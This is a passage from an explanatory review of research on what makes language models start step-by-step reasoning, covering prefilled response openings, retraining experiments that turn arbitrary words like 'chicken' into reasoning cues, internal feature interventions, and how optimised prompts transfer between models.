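Wang and colleagues used two main prompts. In one, they asked the model to solve the problem step by step and put the answer on its own line, and in the other, to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The table gives pass@1 with and without the opening chosen for each combination of model and prompt.

| Base model | Answer goes | Chosen opening | MATH-500, no cue | MATH-500, cue | Change on HumanEval |
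|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | On a line | Blank line, "Okay" | 42.2% | 77.9% | +19.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | In a box | Blank line, "Okay" | 35.2% | 73.6% | +19.4 |
| Olmo 3 32B | On a line | Blank line, "Okay" | 69.8% | 85.2% | +5.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | In a box | Blank line | 46.0% | 91.5% | +14.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | On a line | New line, "To" | 43.6% | 65.6% | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | In a box | "To determine" | 54.9% | 71.5% | −4.0 |
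| Qwen3 14B | On a line | Blank line, "To" | 55.3% | 71.6% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | In a box | "Alright," | 72.2% | 86.6% | −3.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | On a line | Blank line, "The" | 19.3% | 50.6% | +4.5 |

Both prompts already contain a reasoning instruction. Olmo 3 7B scored 42% even though it had been asked to work step by step, so the instruction alone did not make the useful opening likely enough. The cue can also change which prompt scores higher. Without a cue, Olmo 3 32B scores 24 points higher with the answer on a line than in a box, but with the chosen cues it scores 6 points higher with the answer in a box.

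The two Olmo sizes share a cue, but the Qwen3 models need others, and the choice of cue also depends on the prompt. The losses on HumanEval are about the smallest that a benchmark of 164 programming problems can reliably detect. Both losses occur with the boxed prompt, and the same models gain with the other prompt, so the losses don't show that mathematical cues generally harm programming.

With four solved examples added, cues still raised the scores of the Olmo and Qwen3 base models by 16 to 43 points, but SmolLM3's gain fell from 31 points to almost nothing.

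An opening that nearly doubles one model's score can be useless or harmful in another family. None of the openings tested worked for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.5% without an opening and at most 2.0% with one. With solved examples it reached 18.7%, and every opening lowered that score. In most of its failures without examples, Llama gave no answer, so this result is weak evidence about whether it can reason. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes out solutions unprompted, gained 2 or 3 points from its best openings, but Olmo's "Okay" lowered its score by 3 points without examples and 12 with them.

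The search can also miss good openings. "Okay" begins nearly all of SmolLM3's training traces, but the search never proposed it because the model was unlikely to write it after these prompts. This did no harm on MATH-500, where "The", the opening the search chose, scored 51% and "Okay" scored 47%. But on HumanEval, "Okay" raised the score from 17% to 46%, while "The" raised it to only 22%.

Longer replies don't fully explain the gains. Olmo's cue lengthened the average reply from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some openings produced replies twice as long as the cue's and still scored lower than using no cue. The cue also stayed ahead when Wang and colleagues cut all replies to the same length, at limits of 1,000 tokens and up.

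An explicit instruction in the same position scored lower. Wang and colleagues used GEPA, a program in which another language model rewrites a prompt after seeing graded attempts, to write an opening for Olmo 3 7B. The resulting opening, "Let's analyze the problem carefully", scored 67.0% on MATH-500, against 77.9% for the cue. They ran GEPA only once per model, so a better instruction may exist.

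### What training with rewards adds

If a good opening brings out reasoning the base model can already do, training with rewards might work largely by making that opening more common. In Olmo 3 7B, this training raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. In Qwen3 14B, the probability of "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Given the same preceding text, the models before and after reward training differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and made similar predictions after that.

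Wang and colleagues then had one version of Olmo 3 7B write the opening and the other continue it. Here the opening ended two tokens after the first blank line.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Reward-trained model | 43.7% |
| Reward-trained model | Reward-trained model | 75.1% |
| Reward-trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

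The base model does as well as the trained one when given the trained model's opening. The 43.7% is harder to interpret because a base model's first blank line may come after it has given a short answer, which leaves the trained model little to improve.

This is strong evidence about MATH-500, but the cue did not match reward training on every benchmark. On four sets of competition problems, the reward-trained Olmo 3 7B beat the base model with its cue by 5 to 12 points. The scores were closer for Qwen3 14B, where the base model with its cue scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and the reward-trained model scored 26.6%.

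Some of the gain from reward training also depends on the prompt. Olmo 3 32B was trained with a prompt in which the answer goes on a line, and its score with that prompt rose from 69.8% to 89.7%. Its score with the boxed-answer prompt rose only from 46.0% to 54.3%. Prefilling an opening to the response then raised the boxed-answer score to 92.4%, so the trained model had the ability under both prompts but used it reliably only under the one it was trained with.

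Cues matter less after more extensive post-training. The cue "Okay" raised accuracy by 1.6 points in the version of Olmo 3 7B that answers briefly and changed it by 0.1 points in the version that reasons at length. With thinking switched off, "Okay" raised the accuracy of the post-trained Qwen3 4B and 14B by 7 and 6 points. With thinking on, the openings chosen for their base models lowered accuracy by 10 and 7 points and cut replies to about a third of their length. So a cue may fail to transfer even from a base model to the chatbot built on it.

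### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

In Olmo's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". To test whether the word's effect comes from this pairing, Wang and colleagues retrained Olmo 3 7B from the end of pretraining on three versions of a 10-billion-token mid-training set. The first was unedited. In the second, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In the third, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. The starting model, document order and random seed stayed the same. The table gives MATH-500 scores with each word prefilled after a blank line.

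| Opening | Unedited | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | "Okay" also moved to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

After "Chicken", the unedited model tended to invent problems about chicken nuggets. The retrained model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the given problem. It still described a chicken as a bird in ordinary sentences. In the third version, "Okay" led the model to write a new question instead of solving the one in the prompt.

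The rise from 2.4% to 37.2% somewhat overstates the effect of the renaming, because the score without a cue also rose by 9.5 points. Compared with no cue, "Chicken" went from lowering the score by 11.4 points to raising it by 13.9, a change of 25.3 points. The retrained models more often opened their replies with a solution, which may explain their higher score without a cue, though Wang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

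"Okay" kept its effect after the renaming removed it from the mid-training text. The edit cut p(c | x), the probability that the model would write "Okay" after the blank line, from 0.15 to about five in ten million. It left p(y | x, c) largely intact, so the model still reasoned when somebody supplied the word, probably because "Okay" already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining, before mid-training began. Giving the word a new use was therefore much more effective than removing its old use.

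"Hmm" is harder to explain by direct pairing, because it opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces yet worked almost as well as "Okay" in every version except the third, where "Okay" had its new use. The model may have learned from pretraining that "Hmm" introduces somebody thinking aloud, and then extended what it learned from the traces to similar words. Editing the traces can therefore make an arbitrary word trigger reasoning, though a word can have the same effect without thousands of direct pairings.

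### Longer training and a second model

The scores in these experiments are low because the models received only a tenth of Olmo's usual mid-training. Wang and colleagues repeated the renaming on the full 100 billion tokens. With "Chicken", the edited model then scored 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model at the same stage. Both models scored about 75% with "Okay". Without a cue, the edited model again scored higher, at 58.2% against 46.7%. This run removes most of the doubt that the low scores raised about the renaming result, but Wang and colleagues did not run the other edits at full length.

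They also retrained SmolLM3 3B on 2 billion tokens, only 0.55% of which were reasoning traces. This time they replaced "Okay" with "Chicken" only where it opened a trace or a paragraph within one, making about 1,500 changes across 1.7 million documents. The score with "Chicken" as the cue rose from 1.1% to 11.7%, while the score without a cue stayed between 5% and 6%. With traces at 10% of the tokens, the "Chicken" score rose from 1.4% to 25.8%, level with the score for "Okay". This is in some ways cleaner evidence than the Olmo result because the baseline hardly moved.

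The association SmolLM3 learned was also specific enough that the same word had opposite effects depending on the few characters before it. After the edit that moved "Okay" to questions, the word scored 2.4% when it followed a blank line but still scored 25.0% when it followed the marker that opens the model's thinking section, where the training traces had used it.

### "Think duck duck goose"

Wang and colleagues also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the 10-billion-token set and retrained Olmo 3 7B. The first line of the test prompt was either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose", with nothing prefilled.

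| Test | Instruction | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | "Think step by step" | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| MATH-500 | "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4% | 16.5% |
| GSM8K | "Think step by step" | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| GSM8K | "Think duck duck goose" | 4.2% | 18.8% |

On MATH-500, scores rose by 10.1 points with the nonsense phrase and 2.7 with the real one, so the interaction between phrase and training text is 7.4 points. The unpaired formula for one answer per question gives a standard error of 2.9 points, and the true error should be smaller because Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question. GSM8K shows the same pattern. The interaction is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions, though each version of the text had only one training run.

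The edited model's two scores are too close to rank the phrases. More importantly, Wang and colleagues list no score for the prompt without either phrase, so both phrases might help the edited model equally, or neither might help much. In the unedited model, the real phrase scored higher, which suggests that it helped or at least that the nonsense phrase did harm. The experiment supports the claim that training text can erase the difference between a meaningful instruction and a meaningless one. It is weaker evidence that the meaningless instruction now makes the model reason, and the chicken experiment is much more convincing on that point.

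Wang and colleagues note that they compared cues mainly with reward training applied directly to a base model, and that longer post-training may add abilities that no cue can bring out. They also note that Olmo and SmolLM3 both learned from synthetic traces with repetitive openings, which may make their cues unusually strong. A model trained on traces that open in many different ways might have no single best cue.

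### Facts that seldom appear together

The edits show how a phrase can start reasoning, but not why writing out the steps improves the answer. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the benefit to how facts cluster in training text. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections that are common in its training text instead of one that is rare.

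In symbols, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

with the sum running over the possible values of B. Suppose that B is true in 90% of cases where A is true, and that C is true in 80% of cases with B and 10% without it. The chance of C given A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. A model that has never seen A and C together may fall back on how common C is overall, perhaps 40%. Reasoning through B gives it the right figure without any new data.

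Prystawski and colleagues studied a chain of variables in which the training data shows only neighbouring pairs. They proved that, under their assumptions, the best possible model does better on distant pairs if it goes through the variables in between. They then trained small language models from scratch on samples from artificial worlds, each with 100 true-or-false variables, and tested them on pairs that had never appeared together in training.

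Writing out intermediate variables made the models' estimates clearly more accurate when each training sample covered a cluster of variables that strongly influenced one another. It made little difference when samples covered nearly all variables at once. When the clusters grouped variables that had little to do with one another, the models never learned reliable connections to reason from. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help, and direct answers were already almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together in the clustered samples.

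These were simple worlds with no arithmetic, and Prystawski and colleagues say that their findings apply less to prompts with worked examples. Their account still helps explain why gains differ between models. A model whose training text often puts questions next to their answers may not need steps on questions where another model does. Flan-T5, whose training included some of the datasets it was tested on, may be an example.

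### Starting reasoning from inside the model

Researchers can also trigger a chain of thought without changing the prompt, by altering the numbers a model computes internally. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal state into thousands of features, few of them active at once. They looked for features whose activity differed between a step-by-step prompt and a request for the answer alone, then changed the most effective ones only while the model computed its first token. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for six post-trained models.

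| Model | Features changed | Answer alone | Answer alone, features changed | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5 | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

The Qwen3 rows probably make the method look better than it is. On GPQA, those models' step-by-step replies averaged 508 and 510 tokens with little variation, which suggests a limit of about 512 tokens. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, it would have cut off many of the longer step-by-step replies.

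He and colleagues needed different features, layers and strengths for each model, so researchers can't copy the settings from one model to the next. These differences don't show that the models reason by different mechanisms. Each model has its own autoencoder with its own numbering, so feature 8629 in one model doesn't correspond to feature 8629 in another.

The shift that a step-by-step prompt causes in one model's internal state may still work in another model after a linear conversion. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this shift in Qwen1.5-14B and fitted a linear map from its internal states to those of Qwen1.5-7B. Adding the converted shift to the smaller model raised its accuracy on MATH from 8.0% to 20.1% without a reasoning prompt. The post-trained version of the smaller model scored 18.2% with such a prompt. Success depended on what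 the receiving model had learned in pretraining, and the tests across model families are only preliminary.

### Which explanations compete

Prystawski and colleagues explain why intermediate steps are useful, while Wang and colleagues explain what makes a model start writing them, so they can both be right. Llama-3.1-8B might benefit greatly from reasoning for the reason Prystawski and colleagues give, yet fail to start because its training text never linked a common opening to worked solutions. The two accounts suggest different remedies. No opening will supply missing connections between facts, but if a model lacks only the habit of writing steps, a cue or a little further training may be enough.

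The cue and feature accounts overlap more. When He and colleagues changed their feature in Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely first token went from a number or a dollar sign to "Let", as in "Let's". The effect weakened quickly if they made the change even a few tokens later. The change looks very much like a cue produced inside the model, and associations learned in training may connect a phrase such as "step by step" to the feature.

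Researchers disagree about what the feature represents. He and colleagues argue that it reflects reasoning rather than wording. "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think" all activated it, but a prompt asking for text with no substance but many uses of "First" and "Therefore" did not. Suppressing 25 such features in Qwen3 4B cut GSM8K accuracy under a step-by-step prompt from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the replies stayed long. But the suppression lasted for the whole reply, so it may have damaged other abilities too.

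Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they activated 45% to 90% of the supposed reasoning features by inserting a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. For each of the other features, they found either text unrelated to reasoning that activated it or a paraphrase of real reasoning that didn't. They argue that training the autoencoders to keep few features active favours a stable word such as "wait" over reasoning, which takes many forms. This is compatible with the gains from changing a feature, because a feature that only tracks an opening word could still start useful reasoning.

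Researchers also disagree about how much post-training changes beyond the opening of a reply. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, treat reasoning behaviours as already present in the base model and use signals from a reasoning model to decide when to trigger each one. That fits the opening-swap results, although it allows for such decisions throughout a reply. In contrast, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that an internal direction taken from a base model made its reasoning-trained descendant reconsider earlier steps, but had no such effect in the base model. At least for that behaviour, post-training changed how the model responds to a trigger as well as how often the trigger occurs.

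Changing a feature while prefilling the same first words of the response would help to separate the cue and feature accounts. If the gain disappeared, the feature would probably work by changing how the response begins. If much of the gain remained, the feature would have to affect the reasoning that follows.

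## Prompts optimised for one model and used on another

In automatic prompt optimisation, a program searches for a better wording, so a team doesn't need to know how the words affect the model internally. The program uses only one model's scores, so the winning prompt may work because it gives good advice about the task or because it suits a quirk of that model. Testing the prompt on other models helps to distinguish these explanations.

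### One round of the search

*No Loss, No Gain* describes an optimiser called GRACE, which works in rounds:

1. Propose. The model answers training questions with the current prompt. A second language model then sees three questions that the first got right and three that it got wrong, and writes a revised prompt to fix the errors without losing what works.
2. Score. The first model answers a separate set of validation questions with the revised prompt.
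3. Keep. The revision replaces the current prompt only if it scores higher.
4. Revise. The next round starts from whichever prompt survived. After five rejections in a row, the second model shortens the prompt and removes advice that fits only a few questions.

The search runs for at most 80 rounds, and the researchers test the winner on questions that the search never used.

An older optimiser, OPRO (2023), shows the second model earlier prompts and their scores instead of examples of errors. In one run, OPRO searched for a prompt to help DeepSeek-V3 judge whether a premise supports a hypothesis. The first prompt named the three possible answers and scored 89.3%. By the fourth round, the leading prompt told the model to check first whether the hypothesis was "a logically necessary conclusion of the premise", and scored 91.1%. By the twentieth, the leading prompt was back at 89.3%. The test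 had 56 questions, so each change was a difference of one question.

MAPO, another early method, tailored prompts to particular models. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) credit it with being the first to show that different models need different prompts.

### The transfer matrix and retained gain

A transfer matrix has one row for each source model, which the prompt was optimised for, and one column for each recipient model, which the prompt is tested on. Each cell gives the change in the recipient's success rate when it uses the source's prompt instead of a baseline prompt. On the diagonal, each model uses its own optimised prompt.

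The cells are hard to compare because some recipients have more to gain than others. Retained gain corrects for this by dividing the gain from the borrowed prompt by the gain from the recipient's own optimised prompt. If p(A) is the prompt optimised on model A, then

R(A→B) = [s(B, p(A)) − s(B, 0)] / [s(B, p(B)) − s(B, 0)]

A value of 1 means the borrowed prompt works as well as the recipient's own, 0 means it adds nothing, and a negative value means it makes performance worse.

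*No Loss, No Gain* used GRACE to optimise prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning and language tasks, then tested those prompts unchanged on GPT-4.1. It also optimised prompts directly for GPT-4.1.

| Task | GPT-4.1, initial prompt | With DeepSeek-V3's prompt | With its own prompt | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming shapes from drawing commands | 43.0% | 52.0% | 94.5% | 17% |
| Finding translation errors | 72.9% | 80.7% | 85.0% | 65% |
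| Spotting sarcasm | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Recommending films | 75.0% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 77% |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.0% | 82.5% | 96.5% | −47% |
| Average | 74.3% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 30% |

The borrowed prompts therefore kept about 30% of the available gain on average, but the figure depends heavily on the task. The zero for sarcasm means little, because GPT-4.1's own prompt gained only two questions out of 95. The loss on beliefs is 18 questions out of 400, which could be due to chance. The same belief prompt raised the score of another model, Llama-3.3-70B, by 6.8 points. Across all five tasks, Llama gained 7.2 points from DeepSeek-V3's prompts, compared with 16.7 for DeepSeek-V3 itself. The researchers list no prompts optimised on Llama, so the share of its available gain that these prompts kept is unknown.

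The task seems to matter at least as much as the optimiser. Prompts from a second optimiser, PromptAgent, kept only 16% of the available gain when moved from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4.1. But they too did best on translation errors (60%) and films (40%), kept 17% on shapes and lowered the score on beliefs.

A weakness of retained gain is that p(B) is only the best prompt found by one search on B. If that search went badly, a mediocre borrowed prompt will look excellent.

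### Eleven models on a language-inference test

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used the optimiser GEPA to find a prompt for each of 11 models, then tested every winning prompt on all 11. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, and the smallest had half a billion parameters. The tests used 400 questions from ANLI R3, in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

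Borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, and accuracy stayed the same or fell in most of the 110 pairs of different models. Models gave the same answer with a borrowed prompt as with their baseline prompt on 90.4% of questions. The largest exception was the smallest Qwen model, which gave the same answer on only 54.0% of questions when it used the prompt optimised for Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model.

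The matrix is also asymmetric, since A's prompt may help B when B's prompt doesn't help A. But some asymmetry would appear by chance. If about 10% of 400 answers change, the standard error of one cell is up to 1.5 points, and two cells can easily differ by 4 points by chance alone. The average of −1.4 is more reliable than any single cell, though the cells are not independent because they share questions and prompts.

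Two models that give similar answers may respond quite differently to a change of prompt. Chlenski and colleagues gave ten alternative prompts to all 11 models and measured how far each prompt shifted a model's relative confidence in the possible answers to each question. The shifts in one model predicted very little of the shifts in another, with an average r² of 0.09 (r² is the share of variation in one set of numbers that another set explains). GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had similar confidence on the same questions, with an r² of 0.84, but the r² for their shifts was only about 0.10. The figures for commercial models are less reliable because these models often left out the probability of one answer, and the researchers had to fill in a low value.

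There are two reasons not to read this matrix as evidence that reasoning instructions don't transfer. The researchers took each answer from the probabilities of the first token, so no prompt could help by making a model write out its steps. They also describe the changes in accuracy as small, so there may have been little gain to transfer.

### Chess puzzles

The results in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* look more favourable to transfer. The paper optimised prompts for finding the best move in a chess position, then used 559 puzzles to test the best prompt from each of seven source models on the other models. Performance improved in 31 of the 49 pairs, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in two.

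Much of this success comes from the prompt optimised for Jev 1.13. Jev chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, and it solved only 7.3% of the puzzles with the baseline prompt. Yet its optimised prompt helped all seven other models, by between 0.2 points (one puzzle) and 3.1 points. Without that prompt's results, the count falls to 24 improvements and 16 losses.

The largest gain went to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from 14.5% to 17.6%. The best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself reached only 16.3% on average, so the retained gain is about 170%. A figure above 100% shows that the search run on DeepSeek missed a better prompt. The 170% may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each source's prompt by its score on the same 559 puzzles, and a prompt that happens to suit those puzzles could score well on several models.

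The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model and harmed five of the other seven. It was probably a different kind of prompt. Four of the six optimisers clearly improved Flash Lite, and all four add solved puzzles to the prompt. GEPA, whose winning prompts in this study consist largely of written chess advice, raised Flash Lite's score by less than a point. GEPA was the best optimiser for Jev on average. Jev can't write an illegal or unreadable move, so advice on formatting could hardly have raised its score, and whatever helped it must have improved its choice of moves.

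Few of these gains come from written reasoning. With the baseline prompt, five of the seven models that write text replied in 12 to 15 tokens, enough for little more than a move. The other two, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, wrote between 1,500 and 8,300 tokens per position, and no optimiser improved either of them significantly. The chess matrix therefore mostly measures whether advice and examples transfer.

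### Translating a prompt for a new model

If each model works best with prompts written in a certain way, it might be possible to translate a prompt from one model's style to another's. Wang, Liu and colleagues propose PromptBridge, a method that attempts this. It first optimises a prompt for each of 54 practice programming tasks, once on the old model and once on the new one. GPT-5 then compares the pairs and summarises how the new model's prompts differ. For a new task, GPT-5 uses that summary to rewrite the old model's prompt, without scoring anything on the new model.

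The table gives average scores on five programming tests when a team moves from GPT-4o to one of two other OpenAI models.

| New model | GPT-4o's prompt, unchanged | Translated by PromptBridge | Optimised on the new model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 70.7% | 68.0% | 190% |

The table shows that PromptBridge can supply most of the benefit of optimising a prompt for o3 without running the search on the new task. The 87% doesn't measure what share of a transfer loss PromptBridge recovers, because the unchanged prompt in these tests was a human-written default that nobody had optimised for GPT-4o.

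Two thirds of the improvement for o4-mini came from CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, and the practice tasks had included problems from the CodeContests training set. The figure of 190% also means that the search on o4-mini itself did poorly, especially on CodeContests.

Two other tests did start from optimised prompts. On Terminal-Bench, which has 80 command-line tasks, optimisation raised GPT-4o's score from 15% to 18.75%, or from 12 tasks to 15. The same prompt gave o3 no improvement over the default. PromptBridge's translation scored 39% higher, in relative terms, than the prompt reused unchanged. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, an optimised prompt raised o4-mini's score from 38.6% to 42.2%. Translating that prompt instead of reusing it unchanged improved scores by a relative 27% for o3, 16% for Llama-3.1-70B and 2.5% for GPT-4o.

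Telling GPT-5 only the new model's name, without the practice pairs, worked less reliably. For o3, these rewrites raised scores on four of the five tests, but the CodeContests score fell from 48.6% to 31.9%, so there was no average gain. This suggests that the pairs contain useful information about o3 that GPT-5 doesn't already have.

### Portable prompts and receptive models

A low score in a transfer matrix may be the fault of the source's prompt, of the recipient or of the particular combination. One way to separate them is to write each cell as

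change(A→B) = average + portability of A's prompt + receptiveness of B + remainder

where the remainder is the part that neither model explains alone. Jev's prompt would have high portability and Flash Lite's low. If the remainder were small, a team could pick one portable prompt for all its models. If it were large, the team would have to test each pair.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, found differences of both kinds using prompts that they had shortened instead of improved. They began with a worked example that shows a model how to turn requests for Python code into logical expressions. A program split the example into pieces and deleted those it could remove without changing the model's output. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, it removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. It mostly removed ordinary prose and kept labels, constraints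 and logical expressions.

Alfageeh and colleagues then gave each model's shortened prompt to the others. Some models, which they call universal encoders, produced shortened prompts that also worked on other models. Others, called universal decoders, could use most other models' shortened prompts, however much had been deleted. This supports treating the portability of a model's prompts and its receptiveness to other models' prompts as separate properties. The evidence about reasoning is narrow, though, because the program checked each deletion against only two pairs of requests, and preserving an output is easier than improving it.

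Prompts can also have more than one aim, and each may transfer differently. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) optimised sets of system prompts to make a model's writing more varied. Picking one of the prompts at random for each reply raised diversity from 1.92 to 3.43 on a five-point scale, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. If such prompts were used on a new model, a single figure for the gain retained would not show whether that model kept the variety, the quality or both.

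### Task knowledge and ways of working

The matrices seem inconsistent, with mostly gains in chess and mostly losses in language inference. This may be because optimised prompts include two kinds of sentence. Some contain knowledge of the task, such as which chess moves to consider first, which should help any model that can apply it. Others, such as "think step by step", only trigger a way of working, and their effect depends on what the model already does.

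*No Loss, No Gain* also includes the phrase "Let's think step by step" in its experiments, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows percentage-point gains over the initial prompt.

| Task | "Step by step" on DeepSeek-V3 | "Step by step" on GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3's optimised prompt on DeepSeek-V3 | The same prompt on GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | +14.5 | −3.0 | +31.5 | +9.0 |
| Translation errors | +0.7 | −2.1 | +18.6 | +7.9 |
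| Sarcasm | +1.1 | +1.1 | +9.5 | 0.0 |
| Films | −7.9 | −5.0 | +18.6 | +17.1 |
| Beliefs | −7.0 | +0.5 | +5.3 | −4.5 |

The film task fits the explanation best. The reasoning phrase lowered both models' scores, while the optimised prompt raised both by nearly the same amount. Recommending a film requires no long calculation, but a prompt can explain what counts as a good match, and that advice is equally useful to both models. The results on the shapes task also fit, since the phrase helped DeepSeek-V3 a lot but didn't help GPT-4.1. However, this is the only task where the phrase gave either model a sizeable gain, so the table can't show that such phrases generally transfer poorly between models.

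Shapes also fits the other half of the explanation least well. GPT-4.1 gained 51.5 points from its own optimised prompt, so a prompt could teach it a lot, but it gained only 9 from the one optimised for DeepSeek-V3. The two models seem to have needed different help. A few solved examples without steps raised GPT-4.1 from 43% to 70% but lowered DeepSeek-V3 from 65.5% to 62%. A prompt optimised for one model may leave out knowledge that the model already has, or can work out by reasoning, but that another model needs.

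In chess, the explanation fits Jev's prompt if that prompt is mostly written advice, as seems likely. It fits Flash Lite's less clearly, because three or four solved puzzles give some knowledge of the task but can't teach much chess. They may work mainly by showing a model how to respond. The cues that work on base models are the clearest examples of triggers, and the one that outscored an optimised opening on Olmo 3 lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score.

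The language-inference matrix doesn't fit well with the explanation that task knowledge transfers between models. Its models had no room to write out reasoning, so any gain from a prompt must have come from explaining the task or changing how the model weighed the answers. If task knowledge transfers well, those gains should have carried over to other models, but they did not. This may be because the gains were small, in which case the matrix can't support the explanation either.

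PromptBridge assumes something close to this explanation, since its summary is meant to change how a prompt addresses a model while keeping its information about the task. A summary learned from programming also seemed to help o3 plan journeys, but the number of acceptable plans rose only from one to four out of 180.

None of these studies separates task knowledge from working instructions within a single prompt. A direct test would make four versions of one optimised prompt, containing only the task knowledge, only the working instructions, both, or neither. The source and several recipients would then answer the same fresh questions with each version, with enough tokens to reason. If the explanation is right, the knowledge should retain more of its gain on the recipients than the working instructions do. The chess researchers have already sorted the sentences of their best prompts into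 chess advice, formatting, examples and role descriptions. Deleting one category at a time and filling in the matrix again would show which categories transfer.

### From small models to large ones and back

Optimising a prompt takes thousands of model answers, so it would be useful if prompts optimised on small models, which are cheaper to run, also worked well on large ones. The chess paper cites earlier work in which they did, while prompts from large models did worse on small ones. It also cites the GEPA paper, which found that prompts optimised on a small model could outperform optimisers run directly on a larger one. In the chess matrix itself, prompts transferred well from small models to large ones in only a few cases, most clearly Jev and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

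Wang, Liu and colleagues swapped optimised prompts between GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-70B and tested both models on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. GPT-5, the stronger model, scored 99.4% with its own prompt and 97.0% with Llama's, a loss of 2.4 points. Llama scored 79.5% with its own prompt and 68.7% with GPT-5's, a loss of 10.8 points.

Part of the apparent advantage of moving prompts from weaker to stronger models comes from the scale used to measure it. GPT-5 failed about one problem with its own prompt and five with Llama's, a fivefold increase, while Llama's failures rose by half, from about 34 to 51. The relative increase was therefore larger for the stronger model, though a handful of failures is weak evidence for either conclusion. Llama also scored 68.7% with the default prompt, so GPT-5's prompt neither improved on the default nor did any harm.

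Moving a prompt between models of different sizes in the same family could also lower scores. Wang and colleagues tried optimised prompts on different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and nearly every model did best with the prompt optimised for it. On xCodeEval, a set of 106 programming problems, some models scored 50 to 70% lower with another model's prompt than with their own. The examples they single out are moves from a larger model to a smaller one, from 70 to 8 billion parameters in Llama and from 32 to 8 billion in Qwen.

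Prompts may plausibly transfer better from small models to large ones than in the other direction. A small model may need every step spelled out, and a larger one can ignore instructions it doesn't need. A prompt optimised on a large model, however, may leave out instructions that only a small model needs. Alfageeh and colleagues' deletions support this to some extent, since the program could remove 87% of the characters for Llama-3.3-70B at temperature zero but only 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model tolerated even fewer deletions than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the universal decoders coped with heavily shortened prompts.

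A prompt optimised for a smaller model is therefore worth trying on a larger one, since testing one prompt takes far less work than running a new search. The larger model's default prompt is worth testing alongside it, because borrowed prompts did worse than the baseline in about a third of the chess pairs.

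## Choosing instructions when a model generates reasoning data

An unsuitable prompt lowers an application's accuracy. When developers use a prompt to generate training data, it also affects the model they train on that data. They usually start with a set of questions, ideally with known answers, and one or more instructions. A generator model answers each question several times under each instruction. A filter, often a program that compares final answers, discards the reasoning traces that end in a wrong answer, and the developers train the student model on the rest.

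### From success rates to a training mixture

Suppose generator m makes n(i) attempts under instruction i. If the filter keeps every correct trace and nothing else, the expected number of kept traces is n(i) · s(m,i), and their share of the dataset is

share(i) = n(i) · s(m,i) / Σ n(j) · s(m,j)

with the sum running over all the instructions in the pool. If every instruction gets the same number of attempts, the shares are proportional to the generator's success rates. The mixture of reasoning styles then depends on what the generator happens to do well, and it may be one that nobody would have chosen.

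In this invented example, two generators make 1,000 attempts under each of three instructions.

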